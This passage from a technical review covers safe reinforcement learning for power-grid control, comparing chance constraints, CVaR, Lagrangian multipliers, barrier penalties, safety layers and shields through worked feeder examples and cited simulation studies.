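Tabas and Zhang attribute the result to the limited number of disturbances a learner can meet in training. A neural network's response to a new disturbance is also hard to predict from its average performance on old ones. Simple statistics support the first explanation, since a fixed policy that completed 100 episodes in a row without a violation could still plausibly have a true failure rate of 3%.

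The experiment deserves limited weight because the published comparison shows only one training run and one test, so it does not show how often penalised policies fail in general. A different λ, a longer training run or a wider range of disturbances might have produced a safe policy. The network is also small, and its linearised equations approximate the generators' behaviour close to normal operation. This approximation matters most for the restricted policy, whose guarantee holds only if disturbances and modelling errors stay within assumed bounds.

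Later tests of penalties on other tasks had mixed results. Yun, Li and Azizan's heavily penalised vehicle passed every test, but Wolgast and Nieße's dispatch learners still broke limits occasionally with the heavier penalty. A penalised policy can therefore pass a long test, but good behaviour at the end of training is weak evidence that it will.

### Limits on probability and on the worst cases

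A designer can constrain the probability of a violation, or its severity in the worst cases, instead of an average. Tabas and colleagues show that either constraint requires only a small change to the penalty term.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of an unsafe step. The penalty is 1 − δ when a step is unsafe and −δ otherwise, where δ is the permitted share of unsafe steps. Keeping the average penalty at or below zero keeps the share of unsafe steps at or below δ, where discounting gives early steps more weight.

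The usual measure of severity is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average outcome in a chosen share of the worst cases. At the 99% level, for example, it is the average over the worst 1% of steps. The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose policy A exceeds the voltage limit by 0.001 per unit on 10% of steps, and policy B exceeds it by 0.10 on 0.1% of steps:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
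|---|---|---|
| Average excess over all steps | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Share of steps over the limit | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average excess in the worst 1% of steps | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Largest excess | 0.001 | 0.10 |

A linear penalty does not distinguish policy A from policy B. A chance constraint ranks B higher, even though B is far more likely to trip a relay, whereas conditional value at risk (CVaR) ranks A higher.

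Tabas and colleagues also prove that the average excess bounds CVaR. If the average excess is at most δ, the average excess in the worst share s of steps is at most δ/s. With δ = 0.0001, the worst 1% of steps average at most 0.01 over the limit, or 1.06 per unit on the feeder, which is a useful guarantee. For the worst 0.01% of steps, the bound is 2.05 per unit, which is useless because relays would have disconnected the feeder long before it reached that level.

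Grid researchers have begun to use these measures. *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to the cost of cutting off customers, so that learners controlling several small networks avoid rare but expensive shortages. A whole day's total cost can hide one very bad hour, so Wang (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, applies CVaR to the cost of a single operating period. Chance constraints are still rare in reinforcement learning for power systems, according to Su and colleagues.

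These constraints are better than a constraint on an average. If disturbances have no upper bound, no policy can guarantee zero violations, so a limit on their probability is the strictest constraint available. But small probabilities add up over many steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation at each three-minute step means about 17 violations a year. If each of 1,000 buses is allowed that probability separately, up to 10% of steps may have a violation somewhere, so the designer has to constrain the probability that at least one bus is outside its limits. Like a fixed penalty, these constraints give no protection early in training.

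### How much data rare violations need

If a policy completes n independent steps without a violation, a tester can be 95% confident that its true violation rate is below about 3/n. Showing that violations occur less than once in 10,000 steps therefore takes about 30,000 clean steps, or two months of operation at three minutes per step. Showing that they occur less than once in ten years takes 5.3 million clean steps, or 30 years. Real grids need longer tests because their steps are not independent. For example, one cloudy afternoon produces many similar steps.

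A fast simulator can run millions of steps, but its results are only as reliable as its model of rare events, which are the hardest to simulate. A simulator built on the assumption that Spanish generators followed the rules on protection settings would have underestimated the risk of a cascade, no matter how many steps it ran.

Training has the same shortage of data as testing. A learner that minimises CVaR at the 99% level can use about 100 of every 10,000 steps to estimate the worst cases, but at the 99.99% level it can use only one.

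*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) targets levels this extreme. Extreme-value theory fits a curve to the largest losses seen so far and extends it to estimate losses that have not yet occurred. This can greatly reduce the data needed when large losses follow the same pattern as moderate ones. With a relay they do not, because the damage may be slight at a voltage just below its threshold and enormous just above it.

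Another approach is to give the learner feedback before a violation happens. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, note that safety feedback becomes sparse as violations become rare, and that an expected cost doesn't show whether the current state is leading toward one. They train a critic to estimate a risk between 0 and 1 for each state. In the simplest case, a system without randomness, the risk is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, the risk is 0.37 at 100 steps before a violation and 0.82 at 20 steps before. It is zero only if the policy never breaks a limit from that state.

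In a simulated emergency-braking task, their policy stayed within the limits from every starting state they evaluated, and its performance averaged about 1% below the best possible. The other constrained methods either did worse on the task or broke the limits. The exact link between zero risk and permanent safety holds for the true risk, but the learner has only a neural network's estimate of it. That estimate still has to come from examples of violations or from a model that predicts them.

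## Penalties that adjust during training or grow near the limit

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess the weight, and the learner gets no signal about a limit until the system crosses it. Two families of methods keep the penalty in the reward but change how it works. The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training, so the designer chooses an acceptable level of violations instead of the weight. A barrier term grows as the system approaches the limit, so the learner receives a penalty before the system crosses it.

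The Lagrangian method reduces tuning but does not eliminate it, and a barrier penalty provides early warning near the limit. Neither prevents violations during training, because both work through the reward, which the agent receives only after it acts.

### How a multiplier finds its weight

Mathematicians call a penalty weight that adjusts in this way a *Lagrange multiplier*. Training repeats three steps:

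1. Improve the policy, using the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
3. Raise λ if the average cost is above the allowed level d, or lower it if the cost is below d.

The third step follows the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + k × (average cost − d)),

where the step size k sets how quickly the multiplier reacts.

For the small feeder, the cost is v − 1.05, which is negative when the voltage is below the limit. We set d to 0 and k to 20, start with λ = 0, and assume the learner finds the best policy for the current λ in every round. The penalised reward is p − λ(v − 1.05), so full output is best when λ is below the threshold weight of 10 and zero output is best when it is above. All settings tie at exactly 10, and for the table we assume the learner then picks full output.

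| Round | λ | Best setting of p | Voltage | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | +1 |
| 11 | 10 | 1 | 1.10 | +1 |
| 12 | 11 | 0 | 1.00 | −1 |
| 13 | 10 | 1 | 1.10 | +1 |
| 14 | 11 | 0 | 1.00 | −1 |

The feeder voltage is 1.10 per unit for the first 11 rounds. After that, the policy alternates between full and zero output forever. The average voltage over these later rounds is 1.05, so the policy meets the constraint on average but exceeds the limit in half of them. A smaller step size does not help. With k = 2, λ takes ten times as long to reach 10, and then the same alternation begins.

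The safe setting of 0.5 exists, but no value of λ makes it the single best choice. Other problems have no such setting. If a switch could only connect or disconnect the plant, the best way to meet an average limit of 1.05 would be to connect it half the time, but any fixed weight would leave it always on or always off. Such problems need a mixture of policies. One way to get it is to give the policy the current multiplier as an extra input and keep updating the multiplier during operation, so that the controller itself alternates. This suits a limit on an average, such as a monthly energy budget, but it doesn't work for a hard voltage limit, because the feeder is at 1.10 whenever the plant is connected.

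Counting only the excess, max(0, v − 1.05), solves the problem on this feeder. Once λ reaches 11, the best setting is 0.5, the excess is zero, and λ stops changing. The method thus finds a sufficient weight without needing the energy price or the line's resistance. But the excess is never negative, so λ can never fall when d = 0. If exploration adds noise to p with a standard deviation of 0.1, every policy causes some excess and λ keeps rising.

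Allowing a small average excess stops λ from rising indefinitely. If the allowance is 0.0001 per unit, λ settles at about 380 and the feeder exceeds its limit on 2.6% of steps, or 13 a day. If the energy price then doubles permanently, further training raises λ to about 760 and the violation rate returns to 2.6%. This adjustment is the main advantage of a multiplier, because violations would have doubled with a fixed weight.

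The advantage is smaller when conditions change from hour to hour, because the usual method has one multiplier, λ, for all hours. If energy costs twice as much in half of the hours, the best policy for that λ breaks the limit twice as often in those hours and meets the target only on average. The multiplier also has no further effect once training ends and the policy is fixed.

### Oscillation and damping

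A real algorithm improves the policy only a little in each round, but it can still oscillate. Suppose each round changes p by 0.05 times the slope of the penalised reward, which is 1 − 0.1λ, and λ changes as in the table. Starting from p = 0.5 and λ = 0, p swings between almost 0 and almost 1, completing a cycle about every 63 rounds. λ keeps growing while the voltage is too high, so by the time p is back at 0.5, λ is near 20 and pushes the output much lower than necessary.

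*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the oscillations and overshoots of Lagrangian methods to this delay. One remedy, the PID Lagrangian method from 2020, borrows from industrial controllers and adds two terms to λ, one proportional to the current violation and another that depends on how fast the violation is changing. If the learner in the example adds 400 times the current excess to λ, the setting rises once to 0.69 and then settles at 0.5. However, the designer must choose more constants, and damping cannot help when the best policy itself jumps, as in the table.

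Hao and colleagues give a geometric reason why the right weight changes during training. Each update combines a direction that raises the reward with one that lowers the risk of a violation. When the two conflict, only a limited range of weights improves both. If they are equally strong and 120 degrees apart, for example, the weight on safety has to be between 0.5 and 2. If the safety direction then becomes five times weaker, which can happen as violations become rare, the range shifts to between 2.5 and 10, and a weight of 1 that worked earlier now increases the risk. A multiplier can follow the shift only if it rises while violations are becoming rarer. Hao and colleagues' method avoids the problem by removing from each direction the part that opposes the other.

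### Constrained policy optimization

*Constrained policy optimization*, a method from 2017, calculates a new multiplier for every update instead of letting one build up. It predicts how a small change in the policy would affect both reward and cost, then chooses the change with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy

current cost + E[A] / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

Here A is the cost advantage, or how much more future cost an action causes than the policy's average action. A second condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the predictions become unreliable as the two policies diverge.

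Suppose the average setting on the small feeder is 0.48 and an update can change it by at most 0.05. If the cost is v − 1.05, the method stops at 0.50 instead of continuing to 0.53. It responds faster than an ordinary multiplier because it can act before the setting overshoots. But this works only if the cost varies while the voltage is within the limit. If the cost counts only the excess and the recent data contain no violations, the predicted cost is zero for every change, so the constraint doesn't stop the setting at 0.50. The constraint also applies to an average, so exploration noise can still push the voltage over the limit.

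### Multipliers on simulated grids

*PowerZooJax* includes three tasks that compare learners with and without a multiplier. In the largest, the learner runs 54 generators on a 118-bus transmission network, choosing every half hour which to keep on and how much each should produce. It must avoid overloading lines and keep spare capacity of at least 5% of demand. The results below are from tests on new days and are averaged over five random seeds. "Cheapest first" is a fixed rule that switches on the cheapest generators until they cover demand and the reserve.

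| Controller | Cost per day | Steps with an overloaded line | Steps short of reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | £1.58 million | 36% | 7% |
| Cheapest first | £2.89 million | 12% | 1% |
| PPO with multipliers | £3.50 million | 6% | 0% |
| All generators on | £4.34 million | 3% | 0% |

The multipliers eliminated reserve shortfalls and most overloads, but more than doubled the cost. They reduced the average total overload per day by about 99%. Because the plain learner's reward contained only the operating cost, the comparison shows the value of including the limits in training and provides little evidence on whether a multiplier is better than a well-chosen fixed weight. Overloads became more common in conditions outside the training data. When every line's rating was cut by 15% in tests, the learner with multipliers overloaded a line on 16% of steps.

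On a 33-bus feeder, PPO performed worse with the multiplier than without it. The learner could cut or postpone demand at six sites to reduce the energy lost in the lines, while keeping voltages between 0.94 and 1.06 per unit. Plain PPO reduced losses by 34% and left an average of 0.0003 buses outside the range at each step. With the multiplier, PPO reduced losses by only 16% and left an average of 0.017 buses outside the range, about 50 times as many.

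The plain learner did so well partly because its reward did not penalize cutting demand. It cut about 17 megawatt-hours a day to save roughly one megawatt-hour of losses. Cutting demand also raises low voltages, so the learner removed most violations without being penalized for them. Similarly, cheaper actions in Wolgast and Nieße's voltage-control task tended to respect the limits. *PowerZooJax* attributes the multiplier's poor result to a lack of information once violations become rare. The learner then settles on a cautious policy that still breaks the limit occasionally.

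The third task does compare a multiplier with fixed weights. Twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads on a 141-bus feeder cooperate to reduce losses. Learners with voltage penalty weights of 4 and 8 performed almost identically, reducing losses by about 4%, while the learner with a multiplier barely improved on doing nothing. In ordinary conditions, doing nothing already kept every voltage in range, so the weights made little difference. Differences in violations appeared in tests with a narrower range of 0.96 to 1.04. Of the 48 steps in a day, 4.9 had a violation with either fixed weight, 7.9 with the multiplier and 8.7 with no control. The multiplier version applied a single weight to three different costs, including one for wasted solar power and battery commands beyond capacity, and this may have discouraged useful actions.

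The multiplier's step size also needed tuning. It was 0.005 on the transmission network but 0.00002 on the 33-bus feeder, 250 times smaller. Part of this gap comes from different units, since the first task measures violations in megawatts and the second counts buses. But even without having to set λ, a designer still has to choose how fast it changes, and a poor choice can bring back slow learning or oscillation.

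Constrained algorithms also performed unevenly on the nine planning problems in *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), which include generator scheduling and grid storage. They could manage some of the problems, but others exposed basic weaknesses.

### A penalty that grows before the limit

A barrier term addresses the missing warning. The most common form uses a logarithm, which on the small feeder gives the reward

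p + (1/t) × log(1.05 − v).

As the voltage approaches 1.05, the logarithm falls toward minus infinity. The constant t sets how close to the limit this effect becomes strong.

At the best setting, the gain from feeding in more equals the loss from the barrier, and the voltage is 0.1/t per unit below the limit. With t = 10, the margin is 0.01 and the best setting is 0.40. With t = 100, the margin is 0.001 and the best setting is 0.49. Interior-point methods start with a small t and raise it in stages, so the policy approaches the limit from inside.

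With t = 10, the learner can detect the limit long before reaching it. Raising p by 0.01 increases the reward by 0.0075 at a setting of 0.1, by 0.005 at 0.3, and by nothing at 0.4, so a learner that has tried only safe settings can see its rewards level off. With t = 100, most of this warning disappears, because the same increase in p still raises the reward by 0.009 at a setting of 0.4.

A barrier also has no threshold weight, because its slope has no maximum. If the energy price doubles, the margin only halves. Without noise, a poor choice of t wastes solar power but does not make the best policy unsafe.

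But at an average setting of 0.49, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 pushes p above 0.5 on 46% of steps, or 221 a day. On those steps 1.05 − v is negative, so its logarithm is undefined and the algorithm has no reward to learn from. A lower average setting makes such steps rarer but cannot eliminate them, because the noise is unbounded.

A true barrier works if the noise is bounded. Suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value between −0.05 and 0.05. With t = 100, the best average setting is then 0.45, and the voltage never exceeds the limit. A linear penalty cannot ensure this. The result applies to the best policy, though. During training, an update that is too large can still move the average setting above 0.45.

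*Interior-point policy optimization* avoids undefined rewards by applying the logarithm to the average cost instead of the voltage at each step. A single violation changes the average only slightly, and the logarithm stays defined as long as the average is below its limit. However, the barrier constrains only the average, so the voltage can still leave its safe range at individual steps.

### Emergency load shedding on a 39-bus network

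Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested both a multiplier and a barrier on an emergency task. Voltages can stay low for several seconds after a short circuit, and disconnecting some customers helps them recover. The rule in these tests requires every voltage to reach 0.8 per unit within 0.33 seconds after the short circuit ends, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds.

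The simulated network has 39 buses and 10 generators. At each step, the learner can disconnect up to 20% of the original load at each of three buses. The algorithm explores by randomly changing the policy's neural network, testing each changed network in whole simulated emergencies, and moving the policy toward those with the highest rewards. The plain version of the algorithm already has fixed penalties for low voltage, including a deduction of 1,000 if a voltage is still below 0.95 four seconds after the fault.

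The multiplier version comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020). It doubles λ after any round with a violation and halves it after any round without one. The rule reacts quickly, since ten rounds with violations in a row multiply λ by 1,024, but λ never settles on one value. On the small feeder, with a penalty on the excess only, λ would alternate between 8, where full output earns the most reward, and 16, where output at the limit does. Gradual policy updates reduce these swings.

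Their safety measure also gives a warning inside the limit. In the last phase of recovery it is

0.275² − (V − 1.225)²,

where V is the voltage of the bus furthest from 1.225. The measure is positive between 0.95 and 1.5 per unit and highest at 1.225, so the learner earns extra reward for raising voltages well above nominal. It may therefore disconnect more customers than the rule requires.

The barrier version, introduced in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), subtracts a multiple of 1/(V − limit)² from the reward for each bus. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) compares the two versions. After a 0.15-second fault at bus 4, the plain learner failed to bring the voltage at three of the four monitored buses to 0.9 in time, and two of those buses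 also missed the deadline for reaching 0.95. Both safer versions met every deadline at all four buses. They also did better than the plain learner after a fault at bus 7, which had not occurred in training.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The bus 4 fault was one of the nine training scenarios, and the published comparison shows one voltage trace for each method and fault. The three papers do not compare how much load the methods disconnected, so the faster recovery may have required cutting more power to customers. They also do not test whether heavier fixed penalties would have worked equally well.

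The term 1/(V − limit)² is finite on both sides of the limit, so it is not a true barrier. With a limit of 0.95, it equals 10,000 at both 0.96 and 0.94, 400 at 0.90 and 44 at 0.80. Once the voltage is below the limit, this term penalises the learner for raising it back toward the limit, and only the ordinary penalties favour raising it.

Vu and colleagues argue that the voltage almost surely never crosses the limit during training, because a crossing would make the reward infinitely negative and the algorithm keeps increasing the expected reward. This would hold only if every crossing produced a voltage exactly at the limit. A simulation advances in separate steps, so the voltage can cross the limit by going from 0.96 at one step to 0.94 at the next, with a large but finite penalty at both. The limit also rises abruptly at the 0.5-second deadline, so a voltage of 0.85 is acceptable just before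 it and 0.05 too low just after, with no infinite penalty in between.

### The preemptive penalty

Yang and colleagues use a logarithmic barrier that stays defined after a violation. If g is the average cost minus its budget, the penalty is

- −(1/τ) × log(−g) when g is at most −1/τ²
- τg plus a constant otherwise.

The penalty starts as a barrier and changes smoothly into a straight line with slope τ very close to the limit, so noise and poor starting policies no longer make the reward undefined. The reward also includes a small bonus near the limit for actions that reduce the cost.

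The straight part is an ordinary fixed penalty with weight τ, so the threshold weight matters again. For the voltage on the small feeder, the best setting is 0.45 when τ = 20. When τ = 5, the slope never reaches the threshold of 10, so the best policy is full output at 1.10 per unit. The penalty still grows before the voltage reaches the limit, but it no longer guarantees that staying within the limit gives the highest reward.

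Yang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with a speed limit. They set each budget at half the cost incurred by a robot trained without the limit. The table shows averages and 95% confidence intervals over six random seeds for their method and a Lagrangian one.

| Robot | Cost budget | Lagrangian method | Preemptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 260 ± 40 | 240 ± 3 |
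| Walker | 333 | 296 ± 61 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant | 465 | 467 ± 110 | 448 ± 9 |
| Half-cheetah | 450 | 515 ± 294 | 432 ± 16 |

The preemptive penalty kept the average cost within budget for all four robots, with much less variation, and gave a higher average reward. This supports using an early warning, although the bonus may have contributed. None of the tests involved a power grid, and the budgets still allow many violations, so meeting them is a much weaker result than never crossing a hard limit.

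The paper overstates two criticisms of Lagrangian methods. It describes them as applying no penalty near the limit, but a multiplier raised by earlier violations keeps discouraging actions that count against the limit until the multiplier falls back to zero. The paper also states that their total violation exceeds that of its own method by a gap that grows without bound. That cannot be true of a Lagrangian learner that eventually stays within the limit, because its total violation then stops growing.

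### Violations while the learner is still training

A multiplier that starts at zero gives no protection at first. If each round in the first table lasted one day, the feeder would spend 11 sunny days above its limit before the policy changed. A higher starting value would shorten this period, but choosing it requires the kind of guess the method is meant to avoid. Learners with adjustable weights still violated voltage limits during training in the feeder studies by Akter and Nazaripouya and by Hussain and colleagues.

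A barrier can guide a learner that starts inside the limit, but exploration noise can still push the learner past it. The results from Vu and colleagues and the violation rates in *PowerZooJax* were measured during tests, so they do not show how often the learners broke limits while exploring.

Su and colleagues group Lagrangian methods, barrier functions and ordinary penalties together as methods that encourage a learner to respect limits but cannot guarantee that it will. For hard constraints, they point to methods such as safety layers and shields, which can change an unsafe action before it reaches the grid.

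## Correcting an action before it reaches the grid

Safety layers and shields sit between the policy and the equipment. The policy can propose any action, but if a model predicts that the result would exceed the limits, the controller sends a different one. For example, if the policy on the small feeder proposes a setting of 0.8, which would raise the voltage to 1.08 per unit, the inverter receives 0.5 instead.

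Unlike a penalty, a correction works from the first step, even with an untrained policy, and does not depend on a penalty weight. But it needs a prediction of what each action will do, and an error in that prediction can allow a violation. The learner may also come to depend on the correction.

### Safety layers, projection and shields

Choosing the safe action closest to the proposed one is called *projection*. A safety layer, in the original version by Dalal and colleagues, is a projection simple enough to solve with a short formula. When several limits apply at once, or the model is more complicated, an optimisation solver has to search for the closest safe action at each step. (Some papers also use "projection" for methods that adjust the whole policy after an update. Here it means correcting a single action.)

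A shield is a rule that engineers compute beforehand from a model of the system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning.

| Method | Main calculation | What happens to an unsafe proposal | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | A formula at each step | Moves to the closest action that meets a linear prediction | Continuous settings, one limit at a time |
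| Projection by a solver | An optimisation at each step | Moves to the closest action that meets every modelled limit | Continuous settings, several limits |
| Shield | Before operation | Gives way to an action the rule allows | On-off choices |

Authors disagree about which of these methods to call proactive. Su and colleagues count safety layers among "advanced and proactive mechanisms" in their abstract, but later call them reactive. They reserve "proactive" for shields, which they describe as filtering out unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a shield either to give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or to check its choice afterwards. All of these methods act before the grid receives a command, so the label is of little use in judging how well they protect it.

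*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) covers 47 studies of methods that guarantee safety during both training and operation. Six concerned power systems, and all six used simulators.

### The correction formula

The safety layer starts with a linear prediction of the quantity it has to limit:

predicted value = c + g·a.

Here c is the starting value, a is the list of proposed settings, and g lists how strongly each setting affects the result. The term g·a multiplies each setting by its value in g and adds the products. Dalal and colleagues trained a small neural network on records of past steps to estimate g from the current state.

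If the limit is C, an unsafe proposal exceeds it by c + g·a − C. The smallest correction changes each setting in proportion to its sensitivity, because that lowers the prediction most for a given size of change. Subtracting m × g from the settings lowers the prediction by m × (g·g), so m has to equal the excess divided by g·g. The corrected action is therefore

a* = a − g × max(0, c + g·a − C) / (g·g).

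The maximum leaves safe proposals unchanged. On the small feeder, the voltage with no feed-in, c, is 1.00, and g is 0.10. If the policy proposes 0.8, the predicted voltage is 1.08, which exceeds the 1.05 limit by 0.03. The correction is 0.10 × 0.03 / 0.01 = 0.3, so the inverter receives 0.5 and the voltage is 1.05.

The closest safe action isn't always the most rewarding one. Suppose the feeder also has the second plant near the substation, whose full output raises the voltage at the end of the line by only 0.02. If the policy proposes full output from both plants, the formula reduces the far plant to 0.33 and the near plant to 0.87, for a total of 1.19. Reducing only the far plant, to 0.3, would have delivered 1.30. The layer doesn't use the reward, so the policy still has to learn to propose the better combination.

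### Errors in the prediction

If the line's real sensitivity is 0.12 while the layer still uses 0.10, the corrected setting of 0.5 gives 1.06 per unit, just as it did for the policy trained in an inaccurate simulator. To stay within the limit, the setting can be at most 0.05/0.12 = 0.417, for which the layer predicts a voltage of 1.0417. A safety margin of 0.0083 per unit would therefore have prevented the violation. If the sensitivity is 0.10, the same margin wastes a sixth of the energy the feeder could safely deliver.

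Measurements can correct some of the error. Suppose the layer starts from the latest measured voltage and predicts only the change. After measuring 1.06 at a setting of 0.5, it predicts 1.09 for another proposal of 0.8 and reduces the setting to 0.4. The real voltage is then 1.048. At the next step, the setting is 0.42 and the voltage is 1.0504. The error shrinks by a factor of five at each step, but the violation at the first step has already happened, and changes in cloud cover or customer demand can create a new error at any time.

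Dalal and colleagues also used margins. In the ball tasks, where the permitted region is 1 wide, the layer began correcting actions when the ball came within 0.1 of a boundary. This margin never kept the ball from its target, because targets were always at least 0.2 from a boundary. On the small feeder, however, any margin loses energy.

The safety layer's performance also depends on how the training data for its predictions is collected. Dalal and colleagues compared taking a new random action at every step with holding one random action for a whole episode. Holding one action gave more accurate predictions on recorded data but a worse safety layer, so a low average prediction error is weak evidence that the corrections will be safe.

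How well a check works still depends on how accurate its predictions are. In the earlier feeder studies, Akter and Nazaripouya's check had a nearly perfect model and stopped almost all violations, while Hussain and colleagues' network had to learn its predictions and missed some.

### Several limits at once

Dalal and colleagues' formula assumes that at most one limit needs a correction at a time. That assumption suits a ball approaching a wall, but Su and colleagues warn that it may not hold in complex systems.

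For example, suppose the two plants share a cable that can carry only 1.1 times the full output of one plant. If the proposed action is full output from both, it breaks both the voltage limit and the cable limit. The formula calculates a correction for each limit and applies only the one with the larger multiplier m, which here is the voltage correction. The plants then deliver 1.19 in total, which still overloads the cable. Correcting only for the cable would reduce each plant to 0.55 and leave the voltage at 1.066.

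A solver that considers both limits sets the far plant to 0.35 and the near plant to 0.75, which meets both limits exactly. When the predictions are linear, this problem is a quadratic program, and a solver can reliably find the best answer. The full power-flow equations are nonlinear, so the solver may find only a locally closest action, or none at all.

Dalal and colleagues suggest two simpler options. The first is to train one model to predict the worst of several quantities, such as the highest voltage on the feeder, and apply the formula to that value. In a preliminary test with two limits, this worked about as well as treating the limits separately. The second is to try every combination of limits that might need correcting, but a 322-bus network with one upper voltage limit per bus has 51,681 possible pairs, before counting larger combinations.

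Projection can work well when the model is good. Su and colleagues cite a method that builds projection into several learners controlling a distribution grid and has a reported safety rate of 100%. They add that projection needs an accurate estimate of the safe region and takes a lot of computation on large networks.

### When no action is safe

Suppose the substation voltage rises to 1.06. The end of the line is then above its limit even with no solar output. If the policy proposes 0.8, the formula returns −0.1, which would mean drawing power from the grid. The plant has no battery and cannot do that, so a solver would report that the problem has no solution.

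The controller needs a rule for this case. It can choose the action with the smallest predicted violation, here zero output, but the voltage stays at 1.06. If the solver plans several steps ahead, the controller can instead continue with the last successful plan. Krasowski and colleagues describe this approach, which requires each plan to end in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe. A simpler backup is a conservative controller that takes over whenever the calculation fails.

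These rules work only if a safe alternative is available when the controller reaches the difficult state. Checking only one step ahead cannot ensure this, because an action can be safe now but leave no safe action later.

### Shields for batteries and switches

A safety layer can change a setting from 0.8 to 0.5, but it can't adjust a switch this way because a switch can only be open or closed. A shield suits this kind of choice because it can block one of the options.

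For example, a battery that holds 100 kilowatt-hours and charges at 40 kilowatts gains 2 kilowatt-hours in a three-minute step. A shield can block charging above 98 kilowatt-hours and discharging below 2. Su and colleagues cite a controller that replaces commands that would completely fill or empty a battery. Such a rule protects only the battery. If the battery on the small feeder is already full at noon, blocking the charge command does not lower the voltage.

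Alshiekh and colleagues show how to compute a shield when switching has lasting effects. In their example, a tank holds up to 100 litres of hot water. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, while customers draw up to 1 litre a second. To reduce wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment is an opponent that makes the worst possible moves. It finds the states from which the controller can always avoid an overflow or an empty tank, then builds a shield that blocks every action that could lead out of those states. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. It also opens the valve when the water gets too low. The shield does not require a model of how the heater's energy use depends on the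 water level, so the learner can discover this relationship while the shield is active.

This guarantee holds only if the inflow and outflow stay within the assumed ranges. The calculation also grows quickly with the size of the system. Even this simple tank produces a game with 602 states. A grid with 59 lines, each either on or off, has more than 500 quadrillion combinations, before counting different levels of demand. Line-switching controllers therefore usually simulate proposed actions during operation instead of computing a complete rule beforehand.

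Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tests a check of this kind. It simulates each proposed switch one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its rating, the controller does nothing instead. Malik forced a line outage in each of 20 test episodes on a 14-bus grid:

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak line loading | Blocked actions per episode |
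|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| PPO with the check | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with the check | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The check tripled the survival time, but the lines were still overloaded at the peak because blocking a harmful switch does not relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded. The check can even make matters worse by blocking a switch that would reduce an overload. If a line's loading is 1.14 and a switch would lower it to 1.02, the check blocks the switch because 1.02 is still above 0.98. Comparing each proposed switch with doing nothing would avoid this mistake.

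The two-level policy, which first chooses a goal for the network layout, did best and had almost no actions blocked, so most of its advantage probably came from the policy rather than the check. On a larger, 59-line grid, PPO survived every episode without the check and had a peak loading of 0.88. The study reports peak loadings but doesn't count violations. It also contains placeholder text where figures should be, so its results need confirmation.

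Simulating every possible switching action to find a good replacement takes time. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* uses a neural network to predict the risk of overloads after each action, and considers only a small set of promising actions. This saves time but adds another source of prediction error. On a 118-bus grid, more specialised methods performed better than this one.

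*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead revises unsafe actions after the simulated grid has carried them out. A language model suggests better switching actions for unsafe steps in the learner's stored experience, and a simulator checks these suggestions before the learner trains on them. This improved both safety and survival time on 36-bus and 118-bus grids, but it cannot prevent the original violation.

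### Policies that rely on the correction

Correcting unsafe actions can reward the learner for continuing to propose them. Suppose the policy on the small feeder explores with the usual noise of 0.1, and the safety layer reduces any setting above 0.5 to 0.5. If the policy's average proposal is 0.5, the noise puts the setting below 0.5 on half the steps, and the feeder delivers an average of 0.46. If the average proposal is 0.8, the layer reduces nearly every setting to 0.5, so the feeder delivers 0.50. The learner therefore gets more reward by proposing settings well above the limit. If the operator then switches off the layer while the average proposal is 0.8, the voltage averages 1.08.

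Learning also suffers because the layer sends the same action almost every time. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection makes the learner try actions on the edge of the safe set too often and actions inside it too rarely. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones avoids this, but makes it harder to use what the policy has already learned.

A small penalty for each correction can teach the policy where the limit is. Suppose the reward falls by w times the size of the correction. Without noise, any w above zero makes 0.5 the best proposal. With noise, the layer corrects the best policy on 1/(1 + w) of steps, which is half of them for w = 1 and 10% for w = 9. Choosing w is much easier than choosing an ordinary penalty weight, because a poor choice does not cause violations as long as the layer is active and its model is accurate.

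Krasowski and colleagues tested such a penalty on a simulated drone that had to hover near a fixed point. They used five versions of common learning algorithms, each with ten random seeds. The learners without a correction broke limits during training, even after their performance had levelled off, while the corrected learners never did. With both projection and replacement by a random safe action, adding the penalty reduced how often the learners needed correction and gave them a higher reward than the uncorrected learners, on average.

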